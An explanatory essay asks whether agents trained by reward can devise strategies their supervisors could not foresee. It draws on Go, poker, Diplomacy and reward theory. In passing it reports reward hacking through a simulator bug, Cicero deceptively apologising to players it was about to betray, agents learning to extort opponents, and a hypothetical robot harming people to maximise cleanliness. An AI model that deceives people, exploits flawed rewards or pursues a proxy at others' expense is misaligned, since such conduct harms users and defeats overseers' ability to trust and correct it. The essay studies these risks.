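# Can an agent trained by reward devise strategies its designers could not foresee?

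## What the question asks: foreseeing, recognising and measuring a strategy

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program by scoring what it does and altering it so that it earns higher scores in future. Researchers tried simple versions on board games in the 1950s, and companies now use far larger ones on language models. Part of the appeal is that the person who scores the program need not know how to do the task. People disagree about whether scoring alone can produce a device or plan that the scorer could never have thought of, and about what the scorer would have to be able to judge for that to work.

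Suppose someone wants the lightest structure that will carry a given load across a gap. They know about planks and solid beams but have never thought of a truss, a frame of straight bars joined into triangles. The load on a truss mostly stretches or squeezes each bar along its length instead of bending it. A truss can do the job with much less material than a solid beam, because bending heavily stresses the top and bottom of the beam but hardly stresses the part in between.

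The person in this example is the *supervisor* (also called the "overseer" in some of the literature), meaning whoever sets or gives the reward, whether one person, a group, or people working with software. The *agent* is a program that produces designs, say as lists of bars and joints. Its *policy* is the rule, now usually a neural network, that it uses to choose a design. *Reward* is a number the agent receives during training, and the training method changes the policy to get more of it. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) similarly defined a reward signal as one that makes the events leading up to it more likely to recur. He added that this definition doesn't presuppose any feelings in the machine.

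The supervisor can assign the number in two ways. With *outcome reward*, it depends on what happens after the agent acts. The supervisor builds or simulates each design, loads it and weighs it, and might give 0 if it collapses and 1/*m* if it holds, where *m* is the mass in kilograms. If both hold, a 100 kg beam earns 0.01 and a 40 kg truss earns 0.025, although the formula includes nothing about triangles. With *approval reward*, the supervisor looks at the drawing before anyone builds it and bases the number on how good the proposal looks.

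### Three abilities of a supervisor

To *foresee* a strategy is to name it in advance, to *recognise* it is to judge it correctly when shown it, and to *measure* it is to score its results once someone has carried it out. The supervisor in the example cannot foresee the truss, and it is less clear whether they could recognise one. A supervisor who notices that a square of hinged bars folds flat, while a triangle keeps its shape, might understand the drawing within a minute, but another might see a flimsy lattice full of holes and mark it down. Either of them can measure the finished truss by weighing it and hanging the load from it.

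Training by demonstration requires the most from the supervisor, who must produce finished designs, or find someone who can, for the agent to imitate. If those examples are all beams, the agent will learn to design beams. With approval reward, the supervisor only has to recognise a good design. If the agent proposes a truss and the supervisor sees its merit, training will make trusses more common. With outcome reward, the supervisor only has to measure how well a design works. Both kinds of reward therefore leave room for an *unanticipated strategy*, one that the people who set the reward did not and could not name beforehand. But the agent must at some point produce something like a truss before either reward can reinforce it, and that depends on *exploration*, which means trying actions other than those the agent currently rates best.

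A puzzle of Turing's shows how measuring a solution differs from foreseeing it. The task is to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Anyone can check a candidate in seconds without knowing the answer, which is 81. One can search by working upwards from 51 or by picking numbers at random. Turing thought of learning as a similar search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, and he leaned towards the random method because a great many behaviours would probably do. He also saw that if the teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the information reaching the pupil cannot exceed the number of them given. A child who had to discover a poem's text by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times. He therefore wanted a separate channel for instructions.

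People can also measure a strategy's success when they could not have recognised the strategy as a good one beforehand. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes people of the eleventh century who want to cool a house. They might understand a solution that ran cold river water over some of the house's surfaces. A sketch of an air conditioner would mean nothing to them, because they lack the facts that explain why it works, yet they could switch one on and feel the room get colder. Arbital calls an agent *strongly* uncontainable when it can win by using facts its observers lack to form strategies they could not identify in advance as successful. In the example, the sketch fails to persuade if nobody runs the machine or explains how it works. That condition matters a good deal for approval reward, because what a supervisor can recognise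 depends on the help available. A few minutes' explanation of hinged squares and triangles might be enough for a supervisor to recognise the truss as a good design.

To measure a strategy, someone has to carry it out, which is easy for a model bridge but ruinous for some other plans. The result has to arrive while it is still useful, and the score has to track what the supervisor wants. A bridge that passes a one-minute load test may rust through in a year, and a design that exploits a bug in the simulator may hold no weight when built. Exploiting the bug is a case of *reward hacking*, which means getting high reward in a way the designers would not want if they understood it.

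### Knowing the result without knowing the move

It can be reasonable to expect a good result from an agent whose actions one cannot predict, as chess shows. Anyone who could always predict the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov, could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move. Its programmers could not do this, but they could predict that it would win most of its games. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this state of mind after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. His editor returned it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had already described the same idea in his 2008 essay *Expected Creative Surprises*, in a passage that Yampolskiy (2019) quotes in *Unpredictability of AI*. Yudkowsky says that an intelligent agent's moves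 are hard to predict but their result is not, which makes them surprising in a quite different way from random noise.

Comparing Deep Blue with a random player shows that this is an unusual sort of ignorance. Suppose you assign a probability to every legal move before each of Deep Blue's turns. With twenty legal moves, you could give each one 5% and be perfectly calibrated, meaning that things you give a 5% chance happen 5% of the time. Now suppose a second player, which Arbital calls RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those same probabilities. You would have the same beliefs about each player's next move but very different beliefs about how the game will end.

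An opponent should also react in opposite ways to surprising moves by Deep Blue and RandomBlue. Let EU[*x*] be the value that Deep Blue's search gives to a move *x*. If an observer expected *x* and Deep Blue plays *z*, then its search rated *z* above every other legal move, including *x*, so EU[*z*] > EU[*x*]. Perhaps *x* was worse than it looked, but more likely *z* is much better than it looked, and the opponent should expect to lose sooner. RandomBlue chooses its moves at random, so when it surprises the observer, it has probably played a move that the observer rated low for good reason, and the opponent should be encouraged.

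Yampolskiy gives a proof by contradiction that people cannot accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. A person who could do so could make the same decisions and would therefore be equally intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. Yampolskiy allows that statistical prediction may do better than chance. The proof also doesn't rule out recognising a good decision after seeing it, as an amateur can often follow a grandmaster's combination once it is on the board. Even experts sometimes fail to recognise good decisions, however. The Future of Life Institute recounts that professional Go players took moves by the program AlphaGo for mistakes. The best known is Move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol.

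Surprise alone doesn't show that a strategy is good, though. A system can be unpredictable because it searches a region of possibilities that people handle badly, while being less competent than they are. In Arbital's view, this is true of most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things. People who can't predict what a system will do in one domain may still be able to predict what it will do in others. In Arbital's example, a novice cannot imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but can be quite sure that it will not reach out and knock the board over. Similarly, an agent that can only list bars and joints may produce designs that astonish its supervisor, but it can do little else.

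The supervisor needs a reason to expect a light structure that holds. In Yudkowsky's companion essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, a passenger being driven to the airport by a friend predicts the destination but none of the turns, because they believe that the friend plans well, knows the city and wants to get there. Deep Blue's programmers could easily justify a belief about its goal, since they had written the criterion by which it chose moves. The supervisor of a trained network wrote the reward but not the policy, so their evidence about what the policy will aim at is mostly its past scores. Those scores are decent evidence for loads and gaps like those in training and weaker evidence elsewhere.

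### An old quarrel about what comes out of a machine

People were arguing about this before there were computers. In her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, Ada Lovelace wrote that the engine could not originate anything but could do whatever we know how to order it to do. She wanted to temper exaggerated hopes. She also accepted that someone might invent arbitrary laws, set the engine to work on them, and get numbers that nobody would otherwise have thought of obtaining, though she expected this to have little practical use.

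Turing gave Lovelace two answers. The first was that machines surprised him all the time, usually because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do. He argued that the belief that machines cannot surprise us rests on a false assumption, that a mind knows all the consequences of a fact as soon as it knows the fact. The University of Birmingham's *What got lost in translation* finds this answer peculiar, because Lovelace wrote about originating and Turing replied about surprising. The complaint seems fair, since RandomBlue is surprising too. Turing's second answer, about learning machines, is much more relevant. He wrote that the teacher of such a machine will often be very largely ignorant of what goes on inside it, but may still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent.

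Ten years later, when there were machines that learned, Wiener (1960) rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone put into it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, he cited checkers programs that paused between games to reweigh the factors in their judgement, according to which weightings went with wins. After 10 to 20 hours of play, they could beat the person who had programmed them, and their tactics "may be quite unforeseen". Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned that people might understand what a fast machine was doing only long after it had finished. A bottle factory run for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before the owner learned that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory's performance can be measured, in a sense, but productivity is the wrong measure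 and the owner learns of the problem too late. Wiener therefore advised being quite sure that the purpose put into the machine is the one we really desire.

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* shows that he addressed Wiener by name. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". According to the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he held that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from those by rules the programmer specified.

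Samuel's own program does not fit neatly with either his view or Wiener's. In 1959 Samuel reported, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours to play a better game than the person who wrote its program. The program could therefore become more skilled than Samuel, but it relied on a good deal that he supplied. It scored board positions by a weighted sum of features, and Samuel provided the list of candidate features after trying more abstract schemes that ignored the usual checkers concepts and finding that none of them worked. He also fixed the sign of the term for being ahead in pieces, and described that sign as in effect one of the instructions that define the machine's task. With the sign reversed, the program would learn to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces.

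In light of that paper, the two men were largely talking about different things. Samuel was right that the aim came from the programmer, and Wiener was right that the tactics did not. This leaves open whether a supervisor who supplies only the aim will get what they hoped for. Samuel never changed his mind, and in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981) he called Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified".

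### Four views

Current opinion on the truss problem divides roughly four ways.

- **Rewarding results is enough.** Given a sound measure and enough trials, an agent will arrive at the truss, and at things much stranger than a truss, without anyone having to imagine them first.
- **Reward only strengthens what an agent already tries.** Training can make an occasional truss into a habit, but if the agent never puts one out there is nothing to reward, and the real source of the invention lies in whatever gave the agent its first repertoire.
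- **Supervisors should reward plans they can recognise as good.** Scoring the drawing and not the load test gives up some designs whose merit the supervisor cannot see, a *capability cost* (performance lost by choosing a safer training method) worth paying to avoid designs that score well for bad reasons.
- **Supervisors cannot reward what they cannot understand.** A supervisor who cannot follow why a design works cannot tell whether its score reflects what they wanted, so neither approval nor a good test result is a reliable guide to strategies beyond their understanding.

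## The view that rewarding results is enough

David Silver led the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They are the best-known defenders of the idea that a supervisor can get unforeseen strategies simply by rewarding results. They put it most boldly in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which hypothesised that perception, language and the other abilities we associate with intelligence can all be seen as serving the single end of getting as much reward as possible.

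The argument starts from the claim that even a simple goal requires many skills in a complicated world. A squirrel whose only goal is to avoid hunger must still tell good nuts from bad ones, carry them, choose hiding places, remember them, and bluff other animals that might steal the nuts. It doesn't need a separate goal for each skill. Another example is an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect a great many, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, quarry stone or build a corporation, although it is rewarded only for collecting pebbles.

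This is a claim about what high-scoring behaviour would have to include, and an agent still has to find that behaviour. Silver and colleagues conjecture that powerful agents learning by trial and error in rich environments will find it in practice. They give no guarantee about how many trials this would take, and they accept that someone could construct environments in which learning fails. They also think imitation can't replace trial and error. For example, a large set of recordings of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show all the behaviour needed to build a nut harvester.

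### How a win or a loss becomes a strategy

AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, is the clearest case because its designers gave it so little. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described giving the program the rules, a way to score a finished game, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing important. The program received a reward only at the end of each game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

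The program has a single neural network that takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each legal move, along with a value *v* between −1 and +1 that estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is. The network starts with random settings, so both outputs are useless at first.

Before each move, the program looks ahead 1,600 times. Each time, it follows a line of play from the current position *s*, and at each step it takes the move *a* with the highest total of

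Q(*s*,*a*) + *c* · P(*s*,*a*) · √N(*s*) / (1 + N(*s*,*a*)).

Here Q is the average value of the positions the lookahead has reached through that move, P is the probability the network gave the move, and *c* is a constant. N(*s*,*a*) is the number of times the lookahead has tried the move, and N(*s*) is the number of times it has tried any move from that position. The second term is a bonus for moves that seem plausible but have rarely been tried, and it shrinks as the lookahead tries the move more often. When a line reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the program updates the averages for all the moves along the line.

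Suppose the network gives some odd-looking move a probability of 1%. The lookahead tries it, finds that it leads to good positions, and ends up choosing it in 400 of the 1,600 lines. The search now gives the move a probability of 400/1,600, or 25%. Call the search's probabilities π, the network's probabilities *p*, and the final result *z*. After the game, training adjusts the network to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*

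plus a small penalty on large settings. The sum runs over the legal moves, and it pulls the network's 1% towards the search's 25%. When a similar position next comes up, the search starts from a better guess and can use its 1,600 tries to look for something better still.

The squared term deals with *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which of many actions deserve credit for a result. A game of Go can last more than 200 moves, and a single win doesn't show which of them mattered. The program labels every position in the game with the final result, so even a terrible move gets a good label if the player goes on to win. But over millions of games, positions that follow terrible moves lead to more losses than wins, and the network's value for such positions falls. The program can then use that value to identify a bad move without playing the game to the end.

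The program also plays both sides, so its opponent improves at the same rate. A beginner who only ever played a champion would lose every game and get −1 whatever they tried, but against an equal, small improvements change who wins. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) draws on a 2020 interview in which Silver described self-play as stacking "micro discoveries" on top of each other millions of times over. Silver thought it "should come as no surprise" that a system left running like this finds things that people don't know.

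In its first three days of training, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a network to predict the moves of human experts. This network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. This comparison is probably the best evidence for the view that rewarding results is enough, because the two networks had the same design but got their training signal from different sources.

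Sutton (2019) gave a general explanation for results like this in *The Bitter Lesson*, arguing that researchers keep trying to build their own understanding into programs, but methods that use more computation keep overtaking those programs. Sutton considers search and learning the two most important classes of such methods. AlphaGo Zero uses each to improve the other.

### Strategies nobody asked for

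The version of AlphaGo that played Move 37 in 2016 started from much more than the rules. DeepMind first trained a network on about 30 million positions from human games, then improved the system through self-play. Move 37 was a *shoulder hit*, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone. Silver recalls that Go players learn from a young age to play it on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. DeepMind reported that the network trained on human games estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play there. AlphaGo's lookahead, which also drew on what the system had learned from the results of self-play, still rated it the best move.

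Move 37 therefore shows that search and reward can lead a system to override human examples, but not that reward can do without them. AlphaGo Zero is stronger evidence that it can. Silver says that over 40 days of training it rediscovered the *joseki* that people play, the standard corner sequences that Go players have refined over thousands of years. It later dropped some of them for sequences of its own, which professionals now study. The rediscoveries make the later departures more convincing, because they suggest that AlphaGo Zero had found the human openings before it found something that won more often.

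Libratus, a poker program, beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in January 2017. Over 120,000 hands, it won by about 15 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). Dharna and colleagues wrongly call Libratus neural-network-based. It relied on *counterfactual regret minimisation*, as Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, who built it, described in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018).

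In this method, the program plays simulated hands against itself. At each decision it calculates how much more each option would have won than its current strategy did, and adds the difference to a running total called the option's *regret*. It then picks options in proportion to their positive regrets. If the totals are −5 for folding, 10 for calling and 30 for betting, it never folds, calls a quarter of the time and bets three quarters of the time. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, the average of these strategies approaches one that no opponent can beat in the long run. Brown and Sandholm gave Libratus no human hands to copy. They first simplified the game by grouping similar hands and limiting the bet sizes, and Libratus worked out a more detailed strategy as it played.

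Libratus's most striking tactic was the *overbet*, a bet larger than the pot. Brown says that people facing a $100 pot would usually bet between $25 and $100, or $150 if feeling adventurous, while Libratus would sometimes bet around $10,000. Strong players had ignored such bets because they associated them with bad players who go all in for no reason. But if a player overbets with the right mix of excellent hands and bluffs, even an opponent with the second-best possible hand faces a very hard decision. The professionals lost even though Brown's team gave them a log of all of Libratus's cards at the end of each day. Afterwards, they said overbetting was one of the main things they would do more of.

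Diplomacy is a harder test because it has seven players and success depends on alliances. Meta's Diplodocus plays Gunboat Diplomacy, a version in which players can't talk. Its designers first trained a policy to imitate human games, then improved it through self-play while penalising it for straying too far from human-like play. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than every other participant who played more than two games.

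Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked with Meta, told Dharna and colleagues that Diplodocus played Germany, traditionally an army power, mainly as a naval one in the early game. Fleets do little to defend Germany, so the plan relied on France not attacking from the west. Most French players could have attacked but didn't, because they saw a naval Germany as no threat to them. The strategy works because of how people react to it, which may be why the human games were so useful. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues had trained an agent by self-play with no human games. It was superhuman in a two-player version, but it did poorly in the full game against six agents built on human play. In a game like this, an agent that practises only with copies of itself can learn ways of cooperating that don't work with other players.

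Zijlstra has copied some of Diplodocus's ideas but still won't play its full German opening, despite suspecting that it would improve an experienced player's average. Zijlstra finds the opening "uncomfortably committal" and hates the thought of throwing away a game that might have gone well. Experienced players learn to play cautiously and get consistent results. So some of Diplodocus's originality seems to come from maximising its average score without regard for consistency, which its human opponents cared about.

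Meta's Cicero, which plays the version with conversation, is weaker evidence than it first appears. It often went silent towards players it was about to betray, then sent an apology saying it had not seen their message in time. Zijlstra explains that Cicero generated messages consistent with its plans, and a separate filter rejected any that would hurt its position. If the filter rejected them all, Cicero sent nothing. The apology was presumably a phrase that human players often use after a silence. The trick surprised people, but it came from a filter the designers had built and a human excuse, so reward may have had little to do with it.

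The smallest example is M-FOS, a method that Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022 for training an agent to influence how other agents learn. They tested it on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Press and Dyson proved in 2012 that one player, X, can force the long-run average scores to satisfy

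*s*_X − 1 = χ(*s*_Y − 1)

for certain values of χ above 1, whatever the other player, Y, does. If χ is 3, X's gain over mutual defection is always three times Y's gain. Y does best by always cooperating, which gives Y about 1.91 points per round and X about 3.73. This is called *extortion*, and game theorists had overlooked it for decades.

M-FOS scores an agent over a long series of games against an opponent that is also learning, so the agent earns more if it can steer what the opponent learns. Agents trained this way found extortion strategies without being shown any examples, and Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers had not expected this. The strategies were already known, though they had been discovered at most a decade earlier. The result adds to the evidence from Go and poker because these agents were small and had not been built to be champions.

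### What the games have in common

All of these games have exact rules. A simulated game of Go is a real game of Go, so nothing AlphaGo Zero learned in training could fail because a real board behaved differently. The score is also a perfect measure of success, because a player has no goal beyond winning by the rules. Simulated games can also be played quickly. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in training, which would take a person playing ten a day more than 1,300 years. Diplomacy fits this description only partly, because the simulator can reproduce the board but not the people around it, so Diplodocus's designers had to use human data for that part.

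The truss problem is somewhere in between. A computer can test thousands of simulated designs under load in a day, and the physics of bars and joints is well understood, so an agent could plausibly find the truss much as AlphaGo Zero found its openings. But the simulator leaves out whatever its programmers didn't think of. A good bridge is also harder to define than a win at Go.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) accept that agents like AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's more general successor, did not progress from closed problems with precisely defined rewards to open-ended problems whose rewards seem ill-defined. Language models trained on human writing are much more general, but Silver and Sutton think that researchers gave up something valuable in turning to them, an agent's ability to discover knowledge for itself.

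### Rewards taken from the world

They propose to cross the gap by replacing *human prejudgement*, which is close to approval reward, with *grounded* rewards, which are close to outcome reward. A person can still supply a grounded reward by measuring a result, for example by eating a cake and reporting that it was tasty. An expert who reads the recipe and approves of it is prejudging.

Silver and Sutton claim that prejudgement usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on an agent's performance, because the agent can't discover better strategies that the rater fails to appreciate. For example, Kahn (2026) notes in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* that human evaluators might have given a move like Move 37 a thumbs-down, since the experts watching thought it was a mistake. The ceiling is real, but it is higher than Silver and Sutton suggest when they write that agents trained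 on human judgements "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". Raters block only the strategies that they can't recognise as good, and they may recognise some that they could never have foreseen.

Their main example outside games is AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for formal mathematics, which won a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated around 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. A proof checker, however, gives an exact verdict, as the rules of Go do. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also reports that training language models by results works well where a program can compare an answer with a known solution or run code against tests. For creative writing, open-ended questions and complicated agent tasks, developers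 often fall back on learned judges, whose scores are only proxies for what people want.

For everyday goals, Silver and Sutton suggest combining several measurements. If a user asks to get fitter, a separate neural network could turn heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken into a single reward. The network would then adjust how it weighs these measurements according to the user's satisfaction. A small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of learning, and people could correct a bad reward. If an agent were rewarded for making paperclips, for instance, people would become concerned and change its reward long before it used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton admit that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

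*Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) had already explained why correction might come too late. Silver and colleagues had imagined a kitchen robot that learns perception, motor control and even social skills to maximise cleanliness. Glukhov replied that it might instead destroy every source of mess, including the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. A robot can't be allowed to learn not to kill people by killing someone and getting a low score, so someone has to impose that constraint beforehand. The objection assumes that the robot will come up with strategies its owners never considered. It challenges the hope that a supervisor can start with a rough measure and fix it later, since that only works when people can tolerate the consequences of the robot's early mistakes.

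Both men have founded companies on these ideas. Silver left DeepMind and launched Ineffable Intelligence in London, telling friends that it would build a superintelligence that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". In April 2026 the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever in Europe. Its backers include Sovereign AI (2026), a British government investor. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company took on six senior people in September, three of whom had worked with Silver on a program that beat top players at the video game StarCraft II. The funding shows that investors take the view seriously, but Ineffable has not yet provided evidence that the approach works outside games.

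Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reported in July that Sutton had left Keen, John Carmack's AI company, to start Oak Lab. Sutton and co-founder Khurram Javed want agents that never stop learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep updating its approximations. If they are right, the successes in games are a less helpful guide than they seem, because those agents did almost all of their learning in perfect simulators. An agent that learns from the real world has to wait to see the results of its actions. Silver and Sutton make the same point about drug trials, which can't be finished overnight, and suggest that such delays may naturally slow AI's self-improvement.

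### What a single number can express

Even with unlimited trials, the supervisor has to express what they want as a reward. Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, reproduced in the McGill University slides *Reward 2022*, is that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. Silver and colleagues distinguish this from their own hypothesis, which is that pursuing some simple reward in a rich world would produce intelligent abilities. Their hypothesis could be true even if certain goals can't be expressed as a reward. It isn't enough for the supervisor in the truss example, who wants a particular goal achieved.

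Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that reward can't express some goals, at least when it can depend only on the current situation and action. For example, an agent alternates between two rooms, A and B, and presses a left or a right button in each. Its supervisor wants it to press the same button in both rooms, and either button is fine. Always pressing left must then score higher than pressing left in A and right in B. Those policies differ only in room B, so left must earn more than right there. But always pressing right must also score higher than pressing right in A and left in B, which requires right to earn more than left in room B and contradicts the first requirement.

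This problem is easily answered by letting the reward also depend on the agent's previous button. The definitions in *Reward is enough* already allow this, since they let the environment's response depend on everything that has happened so far. The theorem then mostly serves as a warning to check what information the reward is based on. Abel and colleagues give an efficient procedure that either finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists.

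Some goals cannot be expressed as a single reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out the exact conditions a person's preferences must meet for a single reward to capture them. One condition is *continuity*, which implies that a small enough chance of a disaster can always be worth taking for some gain. A supervisor who would never accept any extra risk of collapse to save weight violates this condition.

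Such a supervisor might use the reward from the truss example, which is 0 if the structure collapses and 1/*m* if it holds. Suppose one design weighs 40 kg and always holds, while another weighs 39 kg and collapses with probability *q* because of an occasional gust of wind. The lighter design has the higher average reward whenever (1 − *q*)/39 is greater than 1/40, which means whenever *q* is below 2.5%. An agent trained on this reward would therefore accept almost a 1 in 40 chance of collapse to save one kilogram. If the supervisor changes the reward for a collapse from 0 to −1, the limit falls to 1 in 1,600. A harsher penalty lowers it further, but no finite penalty brings it to zero.

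In practice this may not matter much, because engineers also accept tiny risks, and a large enough penalty would give results that most of them could tolerate. Silver and colleagues point out that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and an aversion to risk. It is harder to choose the weights before seeing what the agent will do with them, as the seemingly harmless 1/*m* shows. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, favour giving the agent several separate rewards. An agent with one number for mass and another for the risk of collapse could offer a range of designs, and the supervisor could see how much each kilogram saved reduces safety before deciding which to build.

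## The view that reward only strengthens what an agent already tries

On this view, training by reward resembles selective breeding, in which a breeder can make a rare coat colour common but has to wait for an animal to be born with it. The first truss might come from random variation, or from the human writing used to train a *base model* (a language model before training by reward).

### What goes into an update

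The argument starts from *policy gradient* methods, the usual way of training language models by reward. They adjust the policy's settings to raise the average reward, *J*. Suppose the agent makes a single choice *x*, such as a whole design, with probability π(*x*), and earns *r*(*x*). The direction that raises *J* fastest is

∇*J* = E[ *r*(*x*) ∇ log π(*x*) ].

Here ∇ log π(*x*) is the change in settings that makes *x* more likely, and E is an average over the agent's own choices. Nobody can work through every possible design, so the method draws *M* samples from the agent and uses

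∇*J* ≈ (1/*M*) Σ *r*(*x*ᵢ) ∇ log π(*x*ᵢ).

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) derives this estimate, known as REINFORCE, and notes that it is correct on average, although the estimate from any one batch can be off. The sum has one term for each design in the batch, so a truss that the agent didn't draw has no term.

Many developers now use a variant called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which subtracts the average reward of a group of attempts from each attempt's own reward. Suppose the agent draws eight designs and the supervisor gives 1 to each that holds and 0 to each that collapses. If one holds, its difference from the average is +7/8 and each of the others' is −1/8. If all eight collapse, every difference is zero, and so is the update, as Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) show in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations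 of Group Relative Policy Optimization*. The update is also zero if all eight hold, so the agent learns nothing from them.

An update can still change the probability of a design that the agent didn't try. A neural network uses the same settings for many designs, so learning to brace a shelf with a triangle might also make trusses more likely. Making a failed design less likely also frees some probability for other designs, but most untried designs are useless, and this effect doesn't favor the truss over them.

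Drawing more samples reduces the noise, but the gradient for a rare strategy is still small. Suppose each design has its own adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that score. The gradient for the truss's score is then π(truss) × (*r*(truss) − *J*). If the truss has a probability of one in a million and earns 1 while almost everything else earns 0, the gradient is about 0.000001. Once the truss has a probability of one half, the gradient is 0.25.

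### Where training ends up

Developers often also penalise the agent for moving away from its starting policy, π₀. They maximise the average reward minus β times the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible policy is then

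π(*x*) = π₀(*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. As their title suggests, this has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting policy as the prior belief and the reward as evidence. Multiplying zero by any amount of evidence still gives zero.

For a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with β = 0.05, the exponential multiplies the weight of a success by e²⁰, or about 485 million. A strategy's final probability then depends heavily on where it started:

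| Starting probability | Probability at the optimum | Average tries before the first success |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 99.8% | 1 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 32.7% | 1 billion |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.05% | 1 trillion |

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) derive the same result for right-or-wrong rewards, which multiply the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. If beams and trusses both pass the test, trusses therefore stay as rare relative to beams as before. The 1/*m* reward is higher for the truss (0.025) than for the beam (0.01), but at this β it multiplies the odds of a truss against a beam by only e^0.3, or about 1.35. To increase that factor, the supervisor would have to scale up the reward or reduce the penalty.

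The zero is mostly a theoretical worry because, as Wu and colleagues explain, a language model normally gives every possible output some probability, however tiny. Without the penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the best output, even one that started at 10⁻¹². The practical obstacle is that training has to sample a strategy before it can reward it, so the last column of the table matters as much as the second. It is also hard to tell a very rare success from an impossible one. Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 failures in a row, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of success is below about 1 in 2,700.

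Better exploration can reduce some of this work. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, studied a simplified class of language models that an algorithm can explore only by drawing samples. They measured the base model's *coverage* by the largest ratio, across responses, of the optimal policy's probability to the base model's. For the strategy that starts at 10⁻⁶, this ratio is about a million. They proved that in the worst case any algorithm needs roughly that many samples, or exp(maximum reward/β) if that is smaller. Deliberate exploration can greatly reduce how many of those samples need scoring. In the truss example, it would reduce the number of load tests but not the number of drawings to generate. They also found that, under some extra assumptions, an algorithm can do better by exploring one step of an answer at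 a time.

### Rewards along the way

Suppose a design takes ten successive decisions, and the agent has a 1 in 10 chance of getting each one right. If it gets a reward only for a finished design, it needs about 10¹⁰ tries to complete one. If the supervisor adds a reward at the halfway point, the agent gets the first five decisions right after about 10⁵ tries, and training makes that half reliable. It then needs about 10⁵ more tries to find the second half, for a total of 2 × 10⁵, which is 50,000 times fewer. With a reward after every decision, it would need about 100.

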